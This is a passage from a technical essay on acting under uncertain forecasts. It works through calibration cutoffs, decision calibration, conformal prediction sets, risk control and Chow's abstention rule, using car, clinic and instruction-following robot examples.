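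Some medical decisions have similar break-even probabilities. Rothblum and Yona take a colorectal cancer example from Gail and Pfeiffer in which the loss is 100 for missing a cancer, 11 for acting on a true case, and 1 for acting on a false alarm. Acting lowers the loss by 89 if the patient has cancer and raises it by 1 if not, so the break-even probability is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

They tested their cutoffs on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They scored decisions by net benefit, which for break-even probabilities below one half ranks cutoffs in the same way as

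(share correctly treated) − t/(1 − t) × (share needlessly treated).

A model is clinically harmful if, at one or more break-even probabilities, using it has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. A model trained on 80% of the patients was well calibrated overall and useful at break-even probabilities between 10% and 40%.

They then trained a model without data on which patients had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. It was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. The cutoff for an ECE of 20 points practically eliminated this harm. But when the team trained models on larger samples, assuming an error of 20 points greatly reduced clinical utility. Cutoffs based on the maximum error often reduced utility too, even when the team used the model's actual maximum error. That error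 came from a few high-risk patients, but it also moved the cutoffs for low-risk decisions, where the model had been useful. The method therefore needs a realistic value of α for the patients the model will be used on, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it can make 11 different forecasts for two outcomes but 92,378 for ten, and engineers would need enough cases to check each one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed decision calibration as an alternative. For a single decision, it requires only that forecasts be right on average within each group of cases for which they recommend the same action. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with the number of outcomes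 instead of exponentially. Their recalibration method led to better decisions about skin lesions than existing methods did.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out how to act on any guarantee weaker than full calibration. They describe a guarantee as a list of tests. Each test is a function h that assigns a weight to every forecast, and a model f passes if

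E[h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] = 0,

where Y is the outcome. If h is 1 for every forecast, the model passes when its average forecast equals the overall frequency. If h is 1 for forecasts below 1% and 0 otherwise, it passes when its forecasts are right on average among the objects that the car would drive past. A fully calibrated model passes every possible test.

Suppose the car's model forecasts the probability that an object is a person, and it gives forecasts of 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.5% and 2.5% to equal numbers of objects. The average forecast is 1.2%, and engineers have confirmed only that 1.2% of all the objects are people. The ambiguity set then contains every combination of true frequencies for the four groups that averages 1.2%. The forecasts could all be correct, or 2.4% of the objects with the two lower forecasts could be people and none of the objects with the two higher ones.

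If the car trusts its forecasts, it drives past the half of the objects rated below 1% and brakes for the rest. Its average loss is 0.7 if the forecasts are correct (half of 0.4 plus half of 1), but 1.7 if all the people are among the objects it passes. Braking every time has a loss of 1 in either case.

To find the best policy, Kiyani and colleagues look for the worst-case belief, the assignment of true frequencies to forecasts that would give the car the highest loss even if it knew the assignment and responded perfectly. Here, one worst case is a true frequency of 1.2% for every forecast. Varying the frequencies could never raise the car's loss, and would lower it if some were below 1%, because the car could then proceed past those objects. The best response to 1.2% is to brake, so the car brakes for every object.

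They prove that the minimax policy can always be found in this way, provided the decision-maker wants the highest expected utility. For each forecast v, the worst-case belief is the probability p that minimises

V(p) + p × Σ λ_i h_i(v),

where V(p) is the expected utility of the best action at p, and the λ_i are numbers, one for each test, that a computer finds by solving a convex optimisation problem. The car then takes the best action for that p. The worst case applies to the whole policy at once, so the car never fears incompatible errors after different forecasts, as it did with the mislabelled sensor in the previous section.

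### The sharp transition

Now suppose the engineers check the two action groups separately and find that people make up 0.4% of the objects rated below 1% and 2% of those rated above it, which matches the average forecast in each group. The model is decision calibrated for this choice, although individual forecasts may still be wrong. For example, the true frequency could be 0.8% for objects rated at 0.2% and zero for those rated at 0.6%.

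Such errors don't affect the average loss of trusting the forecasts. The car drives past both kinds of object, so only their combined frequency of 0.4% matters, and its average loss is 0.7 under every assignment in the ambiguity set. That set includes the case where all the forecasts are correct, and in that case no policy can have an average loss below 0.7. Every other policy therefore has a worst-case average loss of at least 0.7, so trusting the forecasts is the minimax choice.

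Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any finite number of actions. The model has to pass one test per action, and passing further tests doesn't change the policy. They call this a sharp transition because caution doesn't fade gradually as the guarantee becomes stronger. A single model can also serve several users with different losses if it passes the tests for all their decisions.

Full calibration still guarantees more. In the example, the true frequency could be 0.5% for objects rated at 1.5% and 3.5% for those rated at 2.5%. The car would then do better to drive past the objects rated at 1.5%, but the two tests would not detect this.

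If a model has been checked only in bins (ranges of forecasts), the minimax rule is to replace each forecast with the average for its bin and act on that. The four forecasts above formed one bin with an average of 1.2%, so the car braked for all of them. Engineers who recalibrate in bins should place a boundary between bins at the break-even probability, so that the car can trust its forecasts.

The bin rule can also make a car less cautious. If a bin covers forecasts from 0 to 2% and its average is 0.8%, the car proceeds even when the forecast is 1.5%, because proceeding on every forecast in the bin has a known average loss of 0.8.

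Real models pass these tests only approximately. Kiyani and colleagues show that if the discrepancy in each test is at most ε, the worst-case utility of trusting the forecasts is at most m × L × ε below that of the best policy. Here m is the number of actions, and L is the fastest rate at which any action's utility changes with the probability. For the car, m is 2 and L is 100. If ε is 0.1 percentage points, the added loss is at most 0.2. If ε is 0.5 points, the limit rises to 1, which equals the loss from braking every time, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

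### Experiments with bicycles and houses

Some training methods ensure that a model passes a calibration test. If a model with a linear final layer has been trained to minimise squared error, rescaling its forecasts cannot reduce the error, so E[f(X) × (Y − f(X))] = 0, which is the test with h(v) = v. Kiyani and colleagues used this guarantee alone to build a robust policy for two public datasets, and compared it with the plug-in policy of acting as if the forecasts were true.

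In the first, a network predicted the daily number of riders in a bicycle-sharing scheme, and the decision was whether to provide low, normal or high capacity. In the second, it predicted house values in California districts, and the decision was how much to invest. The team calculated the average utility under ordinary conditions, then under two shifts that still passed the test, each designed to be the worst for one of the policies.

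| Conditions | Bicycles: plug-in | Bicycles: robust | Housing: plug-in | Housing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Shift worst for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Shift worst for the plug-in policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Under ordinary conditions, the robust policy's utility was about 2% lower than the plug-in policy's for bicycles and 4% lower for housing. Under the shift that was worst for the plug-in policy, it was about 5% and 7% higher. If these were the only two possibilities, the shift would need a probability of at least 37% for bicycles and 45% for housing for the robust policy to be better on average. That is a high probability for a shift constructed to do as much damage as possible. The experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how often such shifts occur, and a real shift might also break the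 guarantee behind the robust policy.

### Averages and individual cases

All of these guarantees concern averages over many cases. In the first section's example, 2,000 objects were rated at 0.5%, and braking for the 80 that were half-hidden reduced the total loss from 1,000 to 280. Recalibrating the 0.5% could not have achieved this, because all 2,000 objects had the same forecast.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this second kind of loss grouping regret, and show that adding it to the loss from miscalibration gives the total regret. They also use the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast to bound it. In the example, one can conclude from the variance alone only that grouping regret is at least about 70 of the 720. The exact figure depends on how many of the objects have true probabilities on the other side of the break-even point from the forecast. In their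 tests on language tasks, multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall, reduced regret more than ordinary calibration and took fewer resources than retraining the model.

A user who has information that the model doesn't use may therefore have good reason to depart from a calibrated forecast. For instance, a doctor who knows that a patient had hypoxia shouldn't rely on the calibration that Rothblum and Yona's model achieved over all patients.

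### When conditions change

A calibration guarantee can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if every individual risk stays the same. Suppose the system forecasts a 0.4% chance that each object the car drives past is a person. By day, 0.2% of these objects are people, and by night 2.2% are. If 90% of the scenes are by day, the average is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2.2% = 0.4%, so the forecast is calibrated. If the fleet then does half its driving at night, the average rises to 1.2% and the car should brake.

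Engineers can protect against this by testing the forecasts separately by day and by night. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, works out which extra tests cover a family of such changes. In a simulated example with 240 kinds of situation, three extra tests covered the chosen family, and two removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error. The method applies only to changes that engineers specify in advance, and it assumes the risk in each kind of situation stays the same.

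Preciado also found that checking forecasts against a decision isn't necessarily the best way to improve them. In another simulation, corrections aimed at the decision reduced costs by 2.6%, while general-purpose corrections of the same complexity reduced them by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions.

A calibration guarantee is harder to restore when the risks themselves change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough to meet an accuracy target. Its formal guarantees cover only conditions like those in which the system was certified. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, the precision of a previously certified policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data for the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

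Reweighting did not help when the inputs looked the same but the correct answers had changed. When the change was 5% in severity, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was also slow. After 2,000 checks, it had detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

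Recalibrating in advance on clean data doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images and found that temperature scaling barely changed one model's expected calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

### How many cases a check needs

ECE is awkward to check because a tiny change in the forecasts can change it a lot. If a model gives every case a 50% probability and half of them are positive, its ECE is zero. If the model then changes its forecast to 50.001% for the positive cases and 49.999% for the others, all the cases at 50.001% are positive and none at 49.999% are, so the ECE rises to almost 50 percentage points.

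In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show that expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be estimated from data in many practical cases. They propose measuring the error over intervals of forecasts instead, and prove that this measure can be estimated and supports decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit any user's loss and need as few cases as possible.

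Even knowing the ECE may not help with rare, serious harms. Hu and Wu prove that when payoffs range from 0 to 1, a user loses at most twice the ECE because of miscalibration. The car's losses range from 0 to 100, so an ECE of 1 percentage point allows a loss of up to 2, which is more than the loss from braking every time.

Checking a single decision is simpler, because it mainly requires measuring how often the objects the car would drive past are people. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can require too much computation in the general case with many classes. For one choice between two actions, the difficulty is collecting enough cases, not computation.

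Suppose engineers check n such objects and none is a person. As with the car's clean passes through a spot, the 95% upper bound on the true frequency p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Showing that the frequency is below 1% therefore takes about 300 objects, none of them a person. If a harm is a million times as bad as the precaution against it, the break-even probability is one in a million, and showing that the frequency is below that takes about three million cases without the harm.

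A good model can easily fail the smaller check. If the true frequency is 0.4%, there is only a 30% chance that 300 objects include no people. If the sample included one person, the engineers would need 473 objects to keep the upper bound below 1%. With a larger sample, a good model is less likely to fail by chance, since even four people among 1,000 objects give an upper bound of about 0.9%.

The required number of cases applies separately to each kind of situation the guarantee must cover. If a tenth of the objects are seen at night, engineers need about 3,000 objects to get 300 seen at night. The cases must also be independent, so 300 video frames of the same plastic bag count as little more than one case. For a harm with a break-even probability of one in a million, a hospital that treated 10,000 suitable patients a year would need 300 years of records with no instance of that harm.

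## Acting on a set of possible answers instead of one

Checking a very small probability can take millions of cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, needs far fewer because it offers a different guarantee. It outputs a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. A user who accepts sets that miss the true answer in a share α of cases needs coverage of at least 1 − α.

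### Conformal prediction by hand

Suppose a patient with chest pain has either pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, and a model gives a probability for each. Doctors have confirmed the diagnoses of nine earlier patients whom the model never saw in training. Each of the nine gets a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. In ascending order, the scores are

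0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.65, 0.90.

With n past cases, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For α = 20% and n = 9, this is the eighth score, 0.65. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives pneumonia 70% and a clot 30%, the set contains only pneumonia, but if it gives them 60% and 40%, the set contains both.

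The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient resembles the other nine, so that every ordering of the ten scores is equally likely, the score of her true diagnosis has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. In that case, the score is no higher than the threshold, so her set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a worse model produces a higher threshold and larger sets.

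For α = 10%, the threshold is the ninth score, so the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. For α = 5%, the threshold would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so every set must contain both diagnoses. Useful sets with 95% coverage require at least 19 past patients.

The coverage is also an average over the sets of past patients that the doctors might have drawn. With nine patients and α = 20%, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around its mean of 80%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

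### Choosing the best worst case

The choice of treatment depends on the user's goal as well as the set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who wants a level of utility guaranteed with probability 1 − α. The highest level that an action can guarantee with that probability is its value at risk. A user who wants the best average result should instead rely on calibrated probabilities, as the previous section explained.

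Suppose the doctor can choose between three treatments, with these invented utilities:

| Treatment | Pneumonia | Clot |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 10 | 0 |
| Anticoagulants | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 9 |

Giving both is worth only 6 for pneumonia because anticoagulants, which prevent further clotting, can cause bleeding. Kiyani and colleagues recommend applying Wald's maximin rule to the prediction set, which means the doctor chooses the treatment whose lowest utility over the diagnoses in the set is highest. If the set contains only pneumonia, she gives antibiotics, with a worst case of 10. If it contains both diagnoses, the three options have worst cases of 0, 1 and 6, so she gives both treatments. The chosen action's worst-case utility is called its certificate, and the patient receives at least that utility whenever the set contains the true diagnosis.

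For a patient with a 25% chance of a clot, the expected utilities are 7.5 for antibiotics, 3.25 for anticoagulants and 6.75 for both, so someone who trusts the probability would give antibiotics. Using the nine scores above, the doctor would also choose antibiotics at α = 20% but would give both treatments at α = 10%.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better guarantee if the doctor knows only the sets and their coverage, and α is below one half. Whatever treatment she picks, the true diagnosis could always be the one in the set for which that treatment works worst, without violating the coverage requirement.

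Reducing a forecast to a set discards information, but this user loses nothing if the sets are well designed. Suppose a policy assigns each patient a treatment and a certified minimum utility, and the certificates hold with probability 1 − α. Each patient's set can then contain the diagnoses for which that treatment delivers at least the certified utility. The true diagnosis is in the set exactly when the certificate holds, so the sets have the required coverage. Choosing the treatment with the best worst-case utility over each set guarantees at least as much as the original policy did.

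### How utilities shape the sets

The best sets for this purpose aren't necessarily the smallest. Two kinds of pneumonia that respond equally well to the same antibiotic can share a set without reducing the guaranteed utility, but adding a blood clot to that set reduces it from 10 to 6.

Suppose a clinic's patients fall into four equally large groups, with clot probabilities of 2%, 10%, 25% and 40%, and the clinic treats everyone in a group alike. Leaving the clot out of a group's set raises that group's certificate by 4, but the set then misses every patient in the group who has a clot. At α = 10%, the clinic can leave it out for the first three groups, because the average miss rate is (2% + 10% + 25% + 0%)/4 = 9.25%:

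| Clot probability | Prediction set | Treatment | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 10 |
| 10% | Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 10 |
| 25% | Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 10 |
| 40% | Pneumonia or clot | Both | 6 |

The average certificate is 9. At α = 5%, the third group also needs a set with both diagnoses, and the average falls to 8.

In general, let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that some treatment reaches with probability at least t for patient x. The task is to choose a coverage level t for each patient so that θ is as high as possible on average, while the average coverage is at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues show that a single number β is enough to solve this. Each patient gets the t that maximises

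θ(x, t) + βt.

Here β converts coverage into units of utility. If β is 12, adding the clot to the third group's set gains 12 × 0.25 = 3 units from coverage but loses 4, so the clinic leaves it out. In the fourth group the gain is 4.8, so the clinic adds it.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), applies this to real data in five steps:

1. Estimate θ and the treatment that achieves it for each patient, using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.
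2. For any given β, work out each patient's coverage level and form the set of diagnoses for which the treatment reaches θ.
3. Suppose that the new patient has diagnosis y. Find the smallest β at which at least a share 1 − α of all n + 1 patients, including her, have their diagnosis in their set.
4. Keep y in her final set if her set at that β contains it, and repeat for every possible diagnosis.
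5. Choose the treatment with the best worst case over the final set, and report that worst case as the certificate.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the probabilities in the first step are poor, but better probabilities allow higher certificates.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, used 10% for calibration and tested it on the other 20%. They drew up the utilities with the help of an AI system:

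| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The experiments compared RAC with three other ways of building conformal sets, all used with the same worst-case rule, and with a method that recalibrated the classifier and then maximised expected utility. RAC had the highest average certificate at every α, and a higher average utility than the other set-based methods.

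Maximising expected utility gave the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC with α = 2% reduced that share to below 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second test, on film recommendations, RAC with α = 5% recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell further, by 15%.

The X-ray result depends partly on the utility table. For a healthy person, further tests score 6 lower than no action. For a person with COVID-19, no action scores 8 lower than further tests. The two actions therefore break even when the probability of COVID-19 is 6/14, or 43%, and a method that maximises expected utility would take no action for a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 and a 60% chance of being healthy. If doctors find that unacceptable, the table understates the harm of a missed infection,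 and correcting it would make the expected-utility method more cautious too.

### Controlling the expected loss

Coverage counts every miss equally, however harmful it is. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, limits the average loss instead. It applies to losses that never rise as a system becomes more cautious and that cannot exceed some maximum B. Engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

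(total loss on n past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

Adding B allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. For the car from the earlier sections, the setting could be a cutoff, where the car brakes if the probability that an object is a person is above it. Driving past a person has a loss of 100. Suppose the engineers have 999 past objects and want an average loss of at most 0.5. The total loss on those objects can then be at most 400, so they choose the highest cutoff at which the car would have driven past no more than four people. They cannot include the loss of 1 from braking, because that loss rises as the car becomes more cautious.

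Kiyani and colleagues object that methods of this kind either don't specify which action to take given a set of possible answers, or consider only a simple family of policies, such as the cutoffs here.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the prediction set but aim for a low expected loss. For each action, they find the largest loss inside the set and the largest outside it. If the set has coverage 1 − α, the highest possible expected loss is

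inside + α × max(outside − inside, 0).

Suppose the set contains only pneumonia, α is 10%, and the loss is 10 minus the utility. Antibiotics have a loss of 0 inside the set and 10 outside, so the result is 1. Giving both treatments has a loss of 4 inside and 1 outside, so the result is 4. The doctor gives antibiotics because their result is lower.

If treating a clot with antibiotics alone had a utility of −90 instead of 0, the result for antibiotics would rise to 10 and the doctor would give both treatments. RAC would still recommend antibiotics alone for the group with a 10% clot probability, because that group's set doesn't include the clot, even though the expected utility there would be 0 for antibiotics and 6.3 for both treatments.

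Value at risk is a poor goal when the rare cases outside the set can be catastrophic. Wang and Dobriban report that their own method made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule in medical and other safety-critical tests, especially when errors outside the set had serious consequences.

### Decisions from credal sets

Another way to take account of severe outcomes is to look at the average cost of the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. Statisticians call this the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Löhr and colleagues combine it with a credal set Q, an ambiguity set of probability distributions, which they build from similar training cases. Their rule selects the action that achieves

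min over a of [ max over q in Q of E_q[max(cost(a) − v, 0)] ].

Only costs above the threshold v count. They tune v on held-out cases so that roughly the chosen share of costs exceeds it. They tested the rule on simulated patients with these costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

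Suppose a patient is either healthy or septic, the probability of sepsis is between 0 and 30%, and v is 5. The highest expected excess cost is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 for sending her home, 3.4 for flu treatment and 3 for intensive care, so the rule sends her to intensive care. With a point estimate of 10%, the figures would be 1.5, 1.8 and 2.7, and she would go home. She would also go home if the rule used the whole range but counted all costs, because the highest expected cost is 6 for sending her home and at least 8 for the other two actions.

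In the simulation, some septic patients looked almost healthy. Others had an unusual set of symptoms, and the training data contained only about 6 of the 120 patients of this kind. A neural network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The credal method lowered the CVaR to 6.7 but raised the mean cost to 1.97. Sending everyone to intensive care would give a CVaR of 8 and a mean cost of about 5.8.

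Applying the same rule to the network's point estimates, or to credal sets from an ensemble, also lowered the CVaR, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at about three times the mean cost. When the training data included 30 of the unusual patients, the ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4. The ensemble version then scored 6.36, slightly better than the new method's 6.49.

The new method's advantage was therefore greatest when data on a dangerous condition were scarce, the problem Löhr and colleagues built the simulation to represent. They did not compare their method with conformal sets, which have the formal guarantee their credal sets lack.

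### Coverage for particular groups and treatments

In the clinic with four groups, average coverage was 90.75%, but it was only 75% for the group with a 25% clot probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as personalised. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Doctors can approximately guarantee coverage for groups they specify in advance, but this requires more data.

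The guarantee can also fail among patients who receive a particular treatment. Of the clinic's patients who receive only antibiotics, (2% + 10% + 25%)/3 = 12.3% have a clot, which is above the α of 10%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the certificates to hold with probability 1 − α separately among the patients who receive each treatment. The clinic could meet this requirement by giving the third group both treatments. Then 6% of those on antibiotics alone would have a clot, and the average certificate would fall from 9 to 8.

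On two real datasets, Zhu and colleagues' method had much lower miss rates for each action than earlier conformal methods, with competitive utility. But its sets can be more cautious than necessary, because they determine who receives each treatment, and the coverage they must have depends in turn on who receives it.

### Changed conditions and the choice of α

Like calibration, coverage can fail when the mix of cases changes. If the clinic's third group grew to 70% of all patients and each of the other groups shrank to 10%, the miss rate would rise from 9.25% to 18.7%. Engineers can reweight the held-out cases to match a known change, or adjust the threshold as they discover misses.

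A patient's diagnosis is already fixed when the doctor chooses a treatment, but recovery depends on which treatment she chooses. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore defines coverage for the outcome of the action chosen using the set.

Data cannot determine α. Suppose the car's engineers knew the true probability for each object and required coverage of 1 − α for each one. They could leave "person" out of the set only if its probability were at most α, so the car would brake whenever that probability exceeded α. This would make α the break-even probability. The common choice of 95% coverage would treat hitting a person as 20 times as bad as braking, but the table of losses in the first section makes it 100 times as bad, which requires 99% coverage.

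### How people use prediction sets

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so a doctor has to choose among them. She may also have information that the model lacks, such as a swollen leg that suggests a clot. People can also misread the set's coverage. Even researchers often take the 95% of a confidence interval as the chance that a particular interval contains the true value, when it is the share of such intervals that would contain it over many repeated samples.

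*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires the expert to choose from the model's set of possible answers, so the method does not rely on her judgement of when to trust the model. In simulations, this could make experts more accurate. But if the set omits the true diagnosis, she will be wrong, even if she would have recognised it without help.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested prediction sets on human subjects and found that people can use them effectively. It also criticises an earlier test in which the experimenters picked images that favoured the sets, such as ones where the model's top answer was wrong.

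Picking the right label is a different task from choosing the treatment with the best worst case. In the clinic's fourth group, a doctor might see both diagnoses in the set and treat only pneumonia, the more likely one. The 40% of patients with a clot would then get antibiotics alone, with a utility of 0 instead of the certified 6.

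## Choosing the fallback and when to switch to it

In the earlier sections, the doctor could always give both treatments and the car could always brake, so the only question was when to take these conservative actions. A designer also has to decide what the conservative action will be, because an automated system can switch only to an alternative that someone has built in. This alternative is the fallback, and the condition that makes the system switch to it, such as low stated confidence, is the trigger.

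| Fallback | Usual cost | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain (give no answer) | Someone else has to decide | Nobody else is there to decide |
| Ask a person | A delay and the person's time | The person is busy, slow or wrong |
| Slow down | A small delay | Traffic behind cannot slow in time |
| Stop | A longer delay, often for others too | The stopping place is dangerous |
| Refuse an instruction | A useful task stays undone | The instruction was sound and urgent |
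| Gather information | Time, or the price of a test | No result could change the decision |

Slowing down and gathering information keep other options open, since a car that has slowed can still stop or carry on. Abstaining suits a diagnostic model because a clinician will see the patient anyway, but a driving system cannot abstain, because doing nothing leaves the car moving at the same speed.

### Chow's rule

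Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of C_err, an abstention has a loss of C_def, and a right answer has none. If the most probable answer has probability m, giving it has an expected loss of (1 − m) × C_err. The system should therefore answer if

1 − m ≤ C_def / C_err

and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when its top probability is at least 90%. The calculation is the same as for the car's break-even probability, with an error as the harm and abstaining as the precaution.

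The rule treats all errors as equally bad and needs calibrated probabilities. With two possible answers, the top probability is never below 50%, so under the rule a system should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

Engineers who lack calibrated probabilities can still use selective prediction. They rank past cases by an uncertainty score, use the ranking to choose a threshold, and let the system act only on cases that score below it. A higher threshold lets the system act on more cases but usually raises the error rate among them. Researchers plot this error rate against "coverage", the share of cases the system acts on. Coverage in this sense is different from the coverage of a prediction set.

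Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, give an example from a model that recognises people's activities. On a dataset called EGO4D, the model was wrong 36.5% of the time when it acted on every prediction, and 19.9% of the time when it acted only on its most confident 10%. They calculate the expected loss per case as

C_err × (error rate) × (share acted on) + C_def × (share deferred).

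If deferring has a loss of 1, their two error rates give these results:

| Loss from an error | Act on everything | Act on the most confident 10% | Defer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1 |

If an error is more than about five times as bad as a deferral, acting on the most confident tenth of predictions is worse than deferring all of them. The best threshold is where the error rate among borderline cases equals C_def/C_err, the harm of a deferral divided by the harm of an error. This is Chow's rule applied to observed frequencies.

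### The threshold and the uncertainty score

Gaus and colleagues found that the choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of score. Of the seven scores they compared, four came directly from the model's output probabilities, two from Monte Carlo dropout and one from an ensemble of three networks. When they set the thresholds so that the system acted equally often with every score, the scores led to the same decision in at least about 98% of cases on EGO4D.

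They then simulated a robot that had to get through a narrow passage by going left, straight or right. As they relaxed the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When four of the scores each let the robot act on its own in about 40% of cases, their collision rates were nearly identical.

The simulation was crude because it turned activity labels into manoeuvres by an arbitrary numerical rule. The finding also applies only to models that are accurate enough. The scores ranked errors unreliably until the model's accuracy reached about 33% to 70%, depending on which of the three datasets was used. The scores were also little better than chance at detecting kinds of activity the model had never seen.

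### Execute, ask or refuse

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions needs more than one fallback. It should ask about an ambiguous instruction and refuse a dangerous one. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the choice from a table of losses:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

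Suppose the model gives an instruction a 90% probability of being clear, 6% of being ambiguous, 2% of being infeasible and 2% of being unsafe. The expected loss of executing it is 0.06 × 5 + 0.02 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.76. The expected loss is 0.96 for asking and 3.78 for refusing, so the robot executes the instruction. If the probability of clear fell to 88% and the probability of unsafe rose to 4%, the expected loss would be 1.16 for executing and 0.98 for asking, so the robot would ask.

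Comparing the rows in general gives the full rule. The robot executes the instruction if

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe),

refuses if 4 × p(infeasible) + 5 × p(unsafe) > 3, and otherwise asks. The 18 is the extra loss from executing an unsafe instruction instead of asking about it. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear is above 94.7%, refuses when that probability is below 40%, and asks in between. Raising the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 moves the upper threshold to 99% but leaves the lower one at 40%. The robot then asks more questions but refuses no more often.

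Derner fitted the method to 432 household instructions and tested it on written instructions with three small language models, without a physical robot. On new household instructions, its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and an agent with no safeguard. It was significantly better in all 18 comparisons on these instructions, but in only 9 of 18 for new kinds of robot and 10 of 18 on an outside benchmark.

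The method executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The true rate of executing unsafe instructions has an upper bound of about 2%, by the 3/n approximation from the section on calibration. Derner acknowledges seeing test results before finalizing the list of candidate methods and the rule for choosing among them.

Derner's results include a case where the choice of score did matter. One version asked the language model to classify each instruction ten times and used the votes as its probabilities. The votes were often unanimous, so they could not distinguish a safe "clear" from a doubtful one. To avoid probabilities of zero, the method adds a small number of imaginary votes, ν, to each of the four conditions. After ten votes for "clear", the rule above becomes

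10 + ν > 5ν + 2ν + 18ν, or ν < 5/12.

A threshold can only separate cases with different scores. If the fitted ν is above 5/12, the robot asks a question even after ten votes for "clear", so it never executes an instruction. This happened with two of the six model configurations. In those configurations, the voting method had an average loss of 0.49 on the outside benchmark, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the full method, which adds graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

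### Fallbacks that cause harm

In Derner's table, asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2, made up of 1 for the question itself and 1 for the risk that the person insists and the robot gives in. The second part corresponds to a robot that gives in one time in 20, at a loss of 20 each time. If the robot gave in half the time, the loss from asking would be 1 + 10 = 11, and the robot should refuse whenever the probability that the instruction is clear is below about 79%, instead of 40%.

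The car's fallback can be dangerous too. Suppose that stopping causes a harm as bad as hitting a person in 0.5% of cases, for example because a lorry runs into the car. The expected loss of braking rises from 1 to

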